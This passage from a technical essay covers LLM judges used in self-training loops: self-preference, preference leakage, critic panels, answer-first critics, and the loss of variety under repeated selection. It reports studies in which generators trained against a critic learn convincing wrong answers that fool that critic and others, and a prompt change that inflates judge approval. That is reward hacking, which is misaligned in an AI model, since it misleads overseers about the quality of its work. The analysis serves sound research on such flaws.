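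On programming problems, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5 and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the largest Qwen3 model showed no clear bias. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct overall, so its high ratio describes fairly rare errors. Stronger models may also make subtler mistakes, but GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise choices than with rubrics or absolute scores.

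The team then tested for self-preference on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written rubrics. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of four to five points out of 100. The size of this bias is less certain because there was no answer key, so the team used a majority vote of five other models as the reference. Self-preference was especially common on rubrics about communication and emergency referrals, and much less common on checkable instructions. This suggests that, under the medicines policy, self-preference would be more of a problem when a critic judges "appropriate caution" than when it checks for missing sources.

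Another reanalysis, Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found hardly any self-preference in an experiment where five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. A model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a margin of error that includes zero. But every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human versions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

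In a loop, I worry more about that shared taste than about self-preference. When all sixteen candidates come from one generator, a constant bonus for its writing leaves their ranking unchanged. The bonus matters if candidates must reach a fixed pass mark or compete with human-written answers. The shared taste is harder to remove, because any available critic from another company would have it too.

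### Preference leakage

A critic can also favour a generator trained on the output of models related to the critic. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge the copies against one another.

Their leakage score compares two judges. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth higher. If Gemini favours its own student to the same degree, the leakage score is 20%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the results for this pair depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

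| Relation between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The first row came from supervised fine-tuning. When the students instead learned from the judges' choices through DPO, the score fell to 5.2%. Leakage rose steadily with the share of model-written training data, with no threshold below which it vanished. It was highest for subjective tasks such as writing and lowest for mathematics.

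The judges mostly could not recognise their students' work, but a small classifier told three students apart 82% of the time, so the training had left detectable traces. In a separate test, rewriting answers to remove their stylistic patterns cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The medicines company should therefore ask where its generator's earlier training data came from, as well as who made the critic. Even a low leakage score doesn't rule out bias, because the measure only detects disagreement between judges. GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero as a pair, which could mean that neither was biased or that both had the same bias.

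### What a pass rate hides

A pass rate can rise because answers get better or because they get more convincing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt change that raised a judge's approval of an agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt included vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, and the agent's precision at finding defects had not improved.

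Let $a$ be accuracy, the share of candidates that are correct. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct candidates that the critic accepts, and FPR is the false-positive rate. The critic's pass rate is then

$$p=a\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

and the share of accepted answers that are correct is $a\cdot\text{TPR}/p$. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured each of these quantities before and after training a model against its own judgments:

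| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| True-positive rate | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| False-positive rate | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Pass rate, from the formula | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 28% | 21% |

The critic accepted nearly every correct answer both before and after training, but it also accepted many incorrect ones. Before training, filtering raised the share of correct answers from 21% to 28%. After training, filtering raised the share by only one percentage point, so the model would have had almost nothing useful to learn from in another round.

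Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives the judge-truth gap, here written with the accuracy that a held-out check measures:

$$p-a=(1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}-a\cdot(1-\text{TPR})$$

It can never exceed $1-a$, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1. Zhou uses this ceiling to argue that a loop is most exposed to false approval when its generator is usually wrong.

### Zhou's experiment

Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In each round, the generator wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and the same model scored them without seeing the answer key. Zhou accepted answers that scored at least 0.5, paired them with rejected answers to the same question, and trained the generator on the pairs using DPO. A program compared final answers with the key on 1,319 separate test questions, and neither the critic nor the training used the results.

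The main experiment used the four-billion-parameter model and three random seeds. On average, the pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, a slightly larger rise than in the single run used for the table's error rates, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The judge-truth gap therefore grew from roughly 0.51 before training to about 0.74 after it. The critic was already bad, and the loop made it considerably worse. In a longer test of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy barely changed.

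Since the generator and critic shared a model, the critic might have become more lenient during training. To check, Zhou froze the original critic and showed it the trained generator's wrong answers. Its false-positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. After training, the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

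When Zhou used the critic's verdict as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. In a control experiment, Zhou kept the algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches with the answer key. Accuracy rose by three points, and the judge-truth gap changed by less than one point. The critic-based reward, rather than DPO alone, therefore produced the false approvals.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and critic, the pass rate jumped in only three of five runs. Answers became longer in those three runs, whereas with Qwen they had become shorter, so a builder who watched only for growing length would have missed the problem with Qwen.

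### Why a panel of critics can fail

The convincing errors also fooled critics that had taken no part in the training. In one run, Zhou had several models judge the four-billion-parameter generator's wrong answers:

| Critic | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the generator's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
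| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, unanimous | 44% | 55% |

Requiring all three model families to agree barely improved on using Llama alone. Over three runs, the panel did worse, accepting an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three critics accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Each critic then has a false-positive rate of 50%. Because the critics respond to the same plausibility, all three accept a wrong answer about 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% if their mistakes were independent. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the 36% rises to 73%. Adding critics of the same kind slows this rise but doesn't stop it.

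In Zhou's data, the panel's error rate was 55%, and it would have been 47% if the critics had made their mistakes independently. Overlapping mistakes therefore explain only part of the failure. The bigger problem was that training against one critic had raised every critic's error rate.

Using the panel as the reward raised its false-positive rate from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The generator had learned to produce answers that all three critics accepted. The effect carried over to a Qwen3-14B critic outside the panel, whose acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 56% to 85%.

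Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five model families was less biased towards its own members and at least as accurate as those members. The answers it judged came from models that had not been trained against the panel. A panel can be a sensible way to judge a fixed set of answers but become unreliable once a generator starts learning from its votes.

### Making the critic answer first

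Telling the critic to solve the problem itself and reject anything doubtful did not help much. It still accepted 71.9% of the trained generator's wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. Zhou then required the critic to write its own final answer before making any comparison, and counted a pass only if that answer matched the candidate's. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the critic could see the candidate throughout.

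Under this rule, a critic that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making exactly the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems:

$$\text{FPR}\leq 1-\text{solving accuracy}$$

Qwen3-4B could solve about 93% of the problems, so a critic that recomputed the answers independently would have had an error rate of at most about 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, about ten times that. Zhou had asked the critic only to recompute the answer, but it cannot have done so independently. The candidate answer influenced its judgment, an effect known as anchoring.

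Hiding the candidate until the critic had answered worked equally well. On the full test set, this critic accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones. Roughly 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 21% for the ordinary critic. Zhou also used it as the reward in three new runs, where it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

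Some of the benefit may come from extra thinking rather than from committing to an answer early. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary critic could write at most 256 tokens, while the critic that answered first could write up to 2,048 and had its reasoning mode switched on. The experiment therefore does not fully separate the two effects.

The method also needs a critic that can do the task. Zhou tested it on programming problems by having critics choose among sixteen solutions and checking their choices against hidden tests. When an eight-billion-parameter critic answered first, its judge-truth gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23. The gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

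### How far the result reaches

Zhou deliberately kept the generator's accuracy low by turning off its reasoning mode and asking for only a short structured answer. Nobody would normally train a model that way on problems it can solve 93% of the time. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 0.76 to 0.88 and the judge-truth gap fell to 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, accuracy was 0.89 and the critic was slightly too strict, so scores were not inflated.

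The smaller gaps do not necessarily mean better critics. In the reasoning run with the four-billion-parameter model, there were fewer wrong answers after training, but the critic still accepted 54% of them.

Low accuracy also occurs naturally on hard problems, which are often where developers most want a loop to improve performance. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, reasoning normally, solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and its judge-truth gap was 0.28 before any training. Choosing the critic's favourite from sixteen solutions increased the gap to 0.59, while the share that passed the hidden tests rose from 27% to 29%. I think the grade-school result demonstrates the mechanism, and this one is better evidence that it can matter in practice.

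### Answering first when there is no answer key

Exact matching cannot determine whether advice about ibuprofen is appropriately cautious. Zhou leaves such open-ended tasks to future work, but suggests that a critic could commit to a rubric or a test instead of an answer.

For the medicines model, the critic might first see only the question and the policy. It would write that a good answer must say ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make the tablets less effective, may mention the kidney risk, and has no reason to discuss pregnancy or asthma unless the user did. It would then read the candidates and judge them against those criteria. Answer C, with its long list of warnings, could no longer win because every extra risk sounded important.

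Zhou's guarantee would not apply to the list. Deciding whether a sentence adequately covers the kidney risk is still a judgment, and persuasive wording can influence it. There may also be several good answers, so a critic that doesn't list paracetamol as an alternative may penalise an answer for helpfully suggesting it. Committing to the list first also doesn't correct a misread policy. A critic that interprets "caution" broadly will write a broad list and choose C anyway. If the generator and critic both treat a children's dosage as the same as an adult's, the list will contain that error.

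The idea has a little indirect support. Wahi rewrote a judge's rubric for software quality over six rounds, and agreement with the reference ratings levelled off. The only reliable improvement came from constraining the order in which the judge wrote its output. But another model had produced most of the reference ratings, and rating software is fairly different from advising patients.

### Writing the test without seeing the solution

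*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) applies a similar separation to tasks for agents that operate a computer, such as formatting a spreadsheet. One model, called the generator, writes one program that sets up the starting state and another that produces the finished result. A second model writes the test that will score future attempts. If one model did both jobs, its test would tend to check whether an attempt followed the steps the model had used to produce the finished result, rather than whether the task was done.

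The test writer can therefore read the task and inspect the starting and finished states, but it cannot open the programs that produced them. This separation is weaker than in Zhou's method with the candidate hidden, because the test writer can see what one solution looks like. It still prevents the test writer from copying the solution's code into the test.

The pipeline accepts a task only if five conditions hold:

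1. The setup program runs without an error.
2. The solution program runs without an error.
3. The test gives the finished state a score of 1.
4. The test gives the starting state a score of 0.
5. A scan finds no forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points merely because a file exists.

If a condition failed, the test writer sent feedback and the two models tried again, up to five times. A panel of models then removed about 3,100 of the surviving tasks for faults such as ambiguous instructions. A strong model attempted the rest, and the researchers dropped another 1,278 that it could not solve or that were trivial for it. Together, these two filters removed about 12% of the tasks that had satisfied all five conditions, leaving 32,112.

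Training on part of this collection raised the larger of two Qwen3.5 models from 62.2% to 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, and from 54.0% to 56.0% on a separate set of web tasks. The researchers also cite stable training as a sign that the tests were hard to exploit. This is indirect evidence for the barrier, since good tasks and careful filtering could have produced the same stability. The tests check only the final state, so an agent could delete and recreate a file without losing points.

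The third and fourth conditions would be easy to adapt for a written policy. Before using a checklist for the ibuprofen question, the company could test it on a good answer approved by a pharmacist and on copies with deliberate faults: a made-up source, a missing kidney warning when the user's tablets make one essential, or ten irrelevant risks. A checklist that passes any of the faulty copies needs rewriting before the company uses it to train the generator.

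## Selecting candidates and the loss of variety over rounds

A slight preference in the critic's scores can grow into a large change in the generator, because each round starts from the answers selected in the previous one.

### What one round of selection does

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the mathematics of this process. They had image services in mind, where a user sees four pictures, picks a favourite, and the favourites end up in later training data. In their model, the generator produces $K$ candidates, and the chance of choosing candidate $x_k$ depends on its score $r(x_k)$:

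$$P(\text{choose } x_k)=\frac{w(x_k)}{w(x_1)+\dots+w(x_K)},\qquad w(x)=e^{r(x)}$$

A candidate that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to win. If training reproduces the winners exactly, the new generator is the old one multiplied by a weight:

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,H_K(x),\qquad H_K(x)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{K\,w(x)}{w(x)+w(x_2)+\dots+w(x_K)}\right]$$

The average is over the other $K-1$ candidates that $x$ might meet. A text with a weight above 1 becomes more common, and a text with a weight below 1 becomes rarer. When $K$ is large, the denominator is close to $K$ times the average of $e^r$, so $K$ cancels out:

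$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

Suppose half of the generator's ibuprofen answers are short, like A, 30% include one useful caveat, like B, and 20% include a long list of warnings, like C. The critic applies "caution" broadly and scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. In the first round, selection multiplies the shares by 1, 1.65 and 2.72, giving 0.50, 0.49 and 0.54. Dividing by the total, 1.54, gives the new shares.

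| Rounds | A | B | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 32.5% | 32.2% | 35.3% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 8.5% | 22.9% | 68.5% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 10.8% | 87.7% | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.99 |

C makes up 69% of the answers after three rounds and 99% after ten. B, the answer the company wants, gains slightly in the first round, when its score is above average. By the second round the average has passed 0.5, and B declines from then on. A company that checked only the first round would see more of the answer it wanted and might conclude that the loop was working.

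### More rounds, weaker restraint

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is $p(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this matches $t$ rounds of selection exactly when $\beta=1/t$. Three rounds are equivalent to reward training with a penalty of 1/3, and ten rounds to a penalty of 1/10. A team that decides to run a few more rounds is therefore also weakening the restraint on its generator, perhaps without realising it.

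The scale of the scores has the same effect. If the critic scored candidates from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, and the selection rule used the scores without rescaling them, one round would move the generator as far as ten rounds do in the table.

### Why the variance disappears

Selection can only raise the average score if the candidates' scores differ. For large $K$, the formula above gives the exact size of the increase:

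$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

In the example, the first round raises the average of $e^r$ from 1.54 to 1.82. For any $K$ of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the increase is at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest score the starting generator can reach. The average can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, so all the increases together add up to a finite amount. The variances must then also have a finite sum, which is possible only if they shrink to zero.

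The variance of the scores need not fall in every round. In the example, it rises at first, as the three answers become equally common, and then falls. But it always falls to zero eventually, and so does the improvement per round.

Repeated selection restricts the starting generator to its top-scoring texts. With a pass-or-fail critic, these can still include a wide range of answers, but a critic that scores to two decimal places may leave very few. In practice, sampling error also removes some rare texts, even without selection.

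Selection is often meant to reduce variety, for example by removing wrong answers to a mathematics problem. It becomes a problem when the score is related to something the builders never meant to select for, as in an experiment by Ferbach and colleagues. They used a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as planes and cats. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and was retrained on 2,500 selected ones. When the score was a classifier's confidence that an image showed a plane, the other nine classes disappeared within ten rounds, as expected. The researchers then used the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This score was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions grew steadily more uneven.

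Disagreement among the people or models choosing candidates does not necessarily prevent this. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) analyses choices that vary randomly around one shared score. In its model, the expected reward still rises each round, and without the random variation the limit is the same as Ferbach's.

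### Adding data from the starting distribution

Now suppose that half of each training set comes from the starting distribution and half from selected answers. The update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x)=\tfrac12\,p_0(x)+\tfrac12\,p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

C now reaches 35% after three rounds and settles near 38%, with A at 34% and B at 27%. It stays there because selection raises C's share from 38% to 57%, and averaging with the original 20% brings it back to 38%.

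Reference data thus prevents the takeover, but it doesn't correct the critic's preference. C is still almost twice as common as at the start, and B is slightly rarer. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with a fixed share of reference data, the average of $e^r$ stays above its starting level in every later round. In an image experiment with two real images for every selected one, the ten classes stayed roughly equally common while the average score rose and then levelled off.

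They also prove a limit on how far the generator can move from the reference data, but only when selected texts make up less than $1/K$ of the training set. With $K = 16$ candidates, that is about 6%, so the proof does not cover the half-and-half mix. A simpler limit does apply to that mix. Half of every training set repeats the starting distribution, so every answer keeps at least half of its original share. A keeps at least 25% and B at least 15%, so C cannot exceed 60%, however strongly the critic favours it.

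### Fewer candidates and stricter rules

A smaller $K$ slows the loss of variety because the weight $H_K$ cannot exceed $K$. With two candidates per choice, a text can at most double its share in a round. In the example without reference data, C still takes over eventually, but it reaches 41% after three rounds instead of 69%, and 86% after ten instead of 99%.

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation that kept the best of each group of $K$ candidates. With 16 or 32 candidates, the average score rose and variety declined more slowly than with larger groups. The results were almost identical for groups of 256 or more.

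Most real loops select more strictly than Ferbach's formula does. The medicines company keeps the best two of sixteen answers, so a low-scoring answer is kept only when the batch has fewer than two better ones. In the first round, a batch contains no C answers 2.8% of the time and exactly one 11.3% of the time, so C fills about 92% of the training set. After two rounds, it fills practically all of it. If the company instead pooled all the answers and kept the top tenth, C would fill every place in the first round, because it starts with 20% of the answers. Even if half of each training set came from the starting distribution, strict selection would push C almost to its 60% ceiling.

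A strict rule also ignores how far apart the scores are. If the critic gives C 9.1 and B 9.0, C wins every time, just as it would with scores of 9 and 2. A slight bias in the critic therefore does much more damage than it would under Ferbach's formula, where a gap of 0.1 raises the odds by only about 10%.

Keeping the top tenth of answers across many prompts can also reduce the variety of questions. Answers to questions about serious drug interactions may score lower than answers to easy ones, so those questions could drop out of the training data altogether. Choosing the best answers to each prompt avoids this, as does a cap per problem like the one in ReST-EM.

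If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth have an average 1.75 standard deviations above the original average, but only 17% of the original variance. When each round of training fits a new bell curve to the selected scores, the second round raises the average by another 0.72 of the original standard deviation, and the third by 0.30. Even an infinite number of rounds would raise it by only about three original standard deviations in total, with 93% of the increase coming in the first three rounds.

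Keeping all the old data is not enough to prevent the decline. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, analysed a bell-curve generator that keeps the share of candidates closest to some ideal, adds them to all the data from earlier rounds, and retrains on everything. They prove that the variance still goes to zero, though only at a power-law rate, falling quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The original data stays in the pool, but its share falls to a tenth after nine rounds and a hundredth after ninety-nine, whereas in the half-and-half example its share stays fixed.

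Qiao and colleagues focused mainly on hospitals and banks that check synthetic records against their own limited data. A hospital that rarely sees a certain kind of patient may reject realistic records of such patients because they look unusual. The selection rule then favours familiar records, although nobody has expressed a preference for them.

### Alternating between two scores

Falahati and colleagues question whether a loop needs outside data to keep its variety. They suggest choosing with two different scores, $r_1$ for a fraction $q$ of the selections and $r_2$ for the rest. With many candidates, the update is

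$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]}+(1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right]$$

For the medicines model, $r_1$ could measure directness and $r_2$ caution. Suppose for now that the generator writes only A, which is direct, and C, which is cautious. As A becomes rare, the average directness falls, so A has a larger advantage when candidates are selected for directness. This feedback can stop the decline before A disappears.

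How well it works depends on how much the two scores differ. The table gives A's final share when each answer beats the other by one point, or by three, on its own score:

| Selections based on directness | A's final share, gap of 1 | A's final share, gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 7% | 28% |
| 25% | 0% | 22% |

With a gap of three points, A's share stays close to the fraction of selections based on directness. With a gap of one point, the caution score dominates, because C also wins many of the directness selections. Falahati and colleagues call this leakage. If the gap is $\Delta$ and texts within $\varepsilon$ of the top score count as near the top, they measure leakage as

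$$\kappa=e^{-(\Delta-2\varepsilon)}$$

The proof guarantees that both kinds of text survive if each score gets a larger fraction of the selections than the leakage against it. For exact scores ($\varepsilon=0$), a one-point gap gives a leakage of 37%, so the guarantee applies only if each score gets between 37% and 63% of the selections. A three-point gap reduces the leakage to 5%.

The proof also requires that the two high-scoring regions do not overlap and that the generator starts with some texts in each. Texts outside both regions must have a weight below 1 in every round, so that they eventually disappear.

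In an image experiment, the balance between target classes strongly affected how much variety remained. With two targets split evenly, the variety after 25 rounds was equivalent to about three equally common classes. It fell to about two with a 40–60 split and to barely more than one with a 30–70 split, almost the same as with a single score. Five targets preserved the equivalent of about five of the original ten classes. Alternating scores mainly preserves the kinds of variety that are scored, as a test with three learned measures of image quality also showed. When the researchers left the aesthetic score out of the selection, variation in that score collapsed about as far as it did under a single score.

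### A bargain that can leave out the compromise

Falahati and colleagues interpret the result as a bargain between the two scores. A weighted Nash bargaining solution, from game theory, maximises the product of what each side gains over having no agreement, with each gain raised to the power of that side's influence. Here, having no agreement means that the other side's favourite takes over completely. If a share $\alpha$ of the answers are A and the rest are C, the gains are proportional to $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, so the product is proportional to

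$$\alpha^{q}(1-\alpha)^{1-q}$$

This is largest when $\alpha=q$, which is also where the loop settles if leakage is negligible. For example, if a score is used for 30% of the selections, the answer that ranks highest on it appears 30% of the time.

However, the comparison covers only mixtures of A and C, which each score highest on one measure, and the medicines company wants the compromise, B. Suppose A scores 3 for directness and 0 for caution, C scores 0 for directness and 3 for caution, and B scores 2 on both. An even mixture of A and C averages 1.5 on each measure, so B would be better on both. But if the loop alternates evenly between selecting for directness and selecting for caution, and B starts at 30% with A and C at equal shares, B falls to about 1% after ten rounds. This happens because each selection goes mostly to the candidate with the highest score on the measure used, which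 is never B.

Adding the two scores gives the opposite result. B takes over because it totals 4, while each of the others totals 3. Alternating therefore makes sense when a builder wants to keep several good kinds of answer, such as brief ones for pharmacists and fuller ones for patients. A builder should add the scores when all of a policy's rules are meant to apply to the same answer.

Two opposed scores can also hold each other back. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied a case where some of the people choosing are working for a competitor and deliberately pick badly. Written for two scores and large $K$, the change in the first one's average is

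$$q\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r_1}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r_1}]}+(1-q)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[e^{r_1},e^{r_2}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r_2}]}$$

The variance term always helps. The covariance term helps when texts that do well on one score also do well on the other, and hurts when they do badly on it. If the covariance term is negative enough, the average of the first score falls. Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not enough to restore the guarantee of improvement.

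### From the proofs to language models

All of these results rest on simplified assumptions about training. Ferbach and Falahati assume that the generator has unlimited capacity and reproduces the selected texts exactly, including their frequencies. Real training might change the generator less than this in one round, or more, because the generator generalises. Rewarding long lists of warnings about ibuprofen will probably lengthen answers about paracetamol, even if paracetamol never appears in the prompts. The table of shares is therefore a guide to the direction of change, but ten rounds of a real loop need not produce 99% C.

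The proofs also assume that each text's score stays the same from round to round. This assumption holds for a frozen critic with an unchanging policy, but not for a critic that trains alongside the generator.

Falahati and colleagues ran two tests with language models. In the simpler one, they retrained a small GPT-2 model for 20 rounds with two target text lengths. The further apart the targets were, the more varied the lengths remained. This matches the theory, and the scores are unambiguous because they are based on word counts.

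In the other test, which is closer to practice, Qwen-2.5-1.5B generated 500 responses in each of 30 rounds, and the researchers fine-tuned it on selected ones. They used one existing model to score helpfulness and another to score safety. Selecting for either quality alone made the responses worse on the other. With an even split between the two, both scores stayed competitive and the responses kept more variety. Their distinct-2 score (the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total) was about 0.60, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 when selecting on a single score.

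This is useful evidence that two scores can work better than one in a language model. It is weaker evidence for the theory's explanation. A response can easily be both helpful and safe, so the two high-scoring regions may overlap, and the proof does not cover that case.

### Diversity collapse under majority voting

The most detailed language-model evidence comes from loops without an outside critic. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied TTRL, which has the generator answer a problem many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the attempts that agree with it. Because the score depends on the generator's own answers, an answer that becomes more common is also more likely to win the next vote. The researchers call the resulting loss of variety selection-induced diversity collapse.

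They trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way on two sets of competition problems. The table compares its accuracy on a single attempt with the share of problems it solves at least once in sixteen attempts:

| Trained on | Tested on | One attempt, before and after | Sixteen attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | MATH-500 | 67.4% → 79.3% | 89.6% → 83.2% |
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | 10.0% → 16.7% | 32.4% → 16.7% |
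| AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | 5.5% → 4.6% | 30.0% → 18.5% |

The middle row shows an almost complete collapse. The trained model solved five of the thirty AIME 2024 problems on every attempt and never solved the other twenty-five, so fifteen extra attempts added nothing. Before training, it could solve about ten within sixteen attempts. Single-attempt accuracy alone would have shown a clear improvement on those problems.

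The lost answers matter for later rounds because a wrong majority can be overturned only if the generator still sometimes produces the right answer. Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one of the other attempts was right when the majority was wrong. During training on MATH-500, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% between steps 40 and 105. Some of the drop might come from a change in which problems still had a wrong majority, but with a modified version of the method the share rose from 45.3% to 55.5% over the same steps.

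The modified version, EVOL-RL, still gives every majority answer a higher reward than any minority answer, but within each group it gives more to attempts whose reasoning differs from the rest. It also discourages the generator from becoming too certain of its next token and allows larger increases in the probability of rare successful attempts. After training with EVOL-RL on AIME 2024, the model solved 20.6% of those problems in one attempt and 40.9% in sixteen, both higher than the original model's results.

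The bonus for unusual reasoning works because rewarding correctness alone gives the generator no reason to use several good methods instead of one. In a simplified version with known correct answers, a small enough bonus provably makes the best generator use every correct method without making any wrong answer worthwhile. Removing the bonus from the MATH-500 run cut the sixteen-attempt result on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. After training on AIME 2024, the other two changes mattered more than the bonus on several tests.

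The same three additions also helped when candidates were selected using an answer key. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers, they raised the sixteen-attempt result on AIME 2024 by 12.7 percentage points and the single-attempt result by 8.5. So a loop can lose useful variety even when its critic is always right, and it may get better results by rewarding some variety directly.

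## The long-run effect of a biased critic

Ranking candidates by score concentrates a generator's output on whatever scores highest. Many filters instead accept any candidate close enough to what the critic treats as correct and reject the rest. If the critic is slightly biased, a loop with such a filter can improve for several rounds and then get worse, even though the critic never changes.

### An example on a scale of caution

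Suppose each answer has a caution score, where zero is ideal, negative scores are too careless and positive scores are too cautious. The medicines generator starts with an average score of −1. The critic accepts answers within a band centred on 0.3, so it is biased towards too much caution, but the band also includes zero.

The generator's answers vary around their average, and those nearer the middle of the band pass more often. The accepted answers are therefore closer to 0.3 on average than the full set of candidates, and training moves the generator to this new average. If each round leaves 70% of the distance to the critic's centre, the average after $k$ rounds is

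$$0.3-1.3\times 0.7^{k}$$

| Round | Average caution | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | −0.34 | 0.34 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The error falls to about 0.01 at round four, then grows towards 0.3. The critic's pass rate doesn't show this growth, because it keeps rising as the generator approaches the middle of the band. To stop at round four, the company would need a measure of caution that does not come from the critic.

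How the error changes also depends on where the generator starts. A generator that starts at 1 never crosses zero on its way to 0.3, so its error falls and levels off without rising again. One that starts at 0.1 gets worse from the first round.

### How the critic pulls the generator

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved that a loop behaves this way in linear regression, where a model predicts a number $y$ by giving each of its inputs $x$ a weight. The generator's first weights come from real data. In each round it makes predictions for new inputs and adds random noise to them. The critic has weights of its own, $\theta_c$, which may differ from the true weights $\theta^*$, and it accepts a synthetic example if

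$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\,\|x\|+\sigma_c$$

Here $r$ sets how strict the critic is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The critic's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^*$. The loop then fits new weights to the accepted examples alone, so the real data influence later rounds only through the starting point.

The proof arranges the inputs so that each weight changes independently, much like the number on the caution scale. Let $e_k$ be one weight's distance from the critic's centre and $h$ half the width of the accepted band, both in standard deviations of the noise. With $Z$ as a standard normal variable, the next distance is

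$$e_{k+1}=e_k+\mathbb{E}\big[Z \,\big|\, -h-e_k\le Z\le h-e_k\big]+\text{sampling noise}$$

Apart from the noise, each round multiplies the distance by at most

$$\rho=\mathrm{Var}\big(Z \,\big|\, |Z|\le h\big)$$

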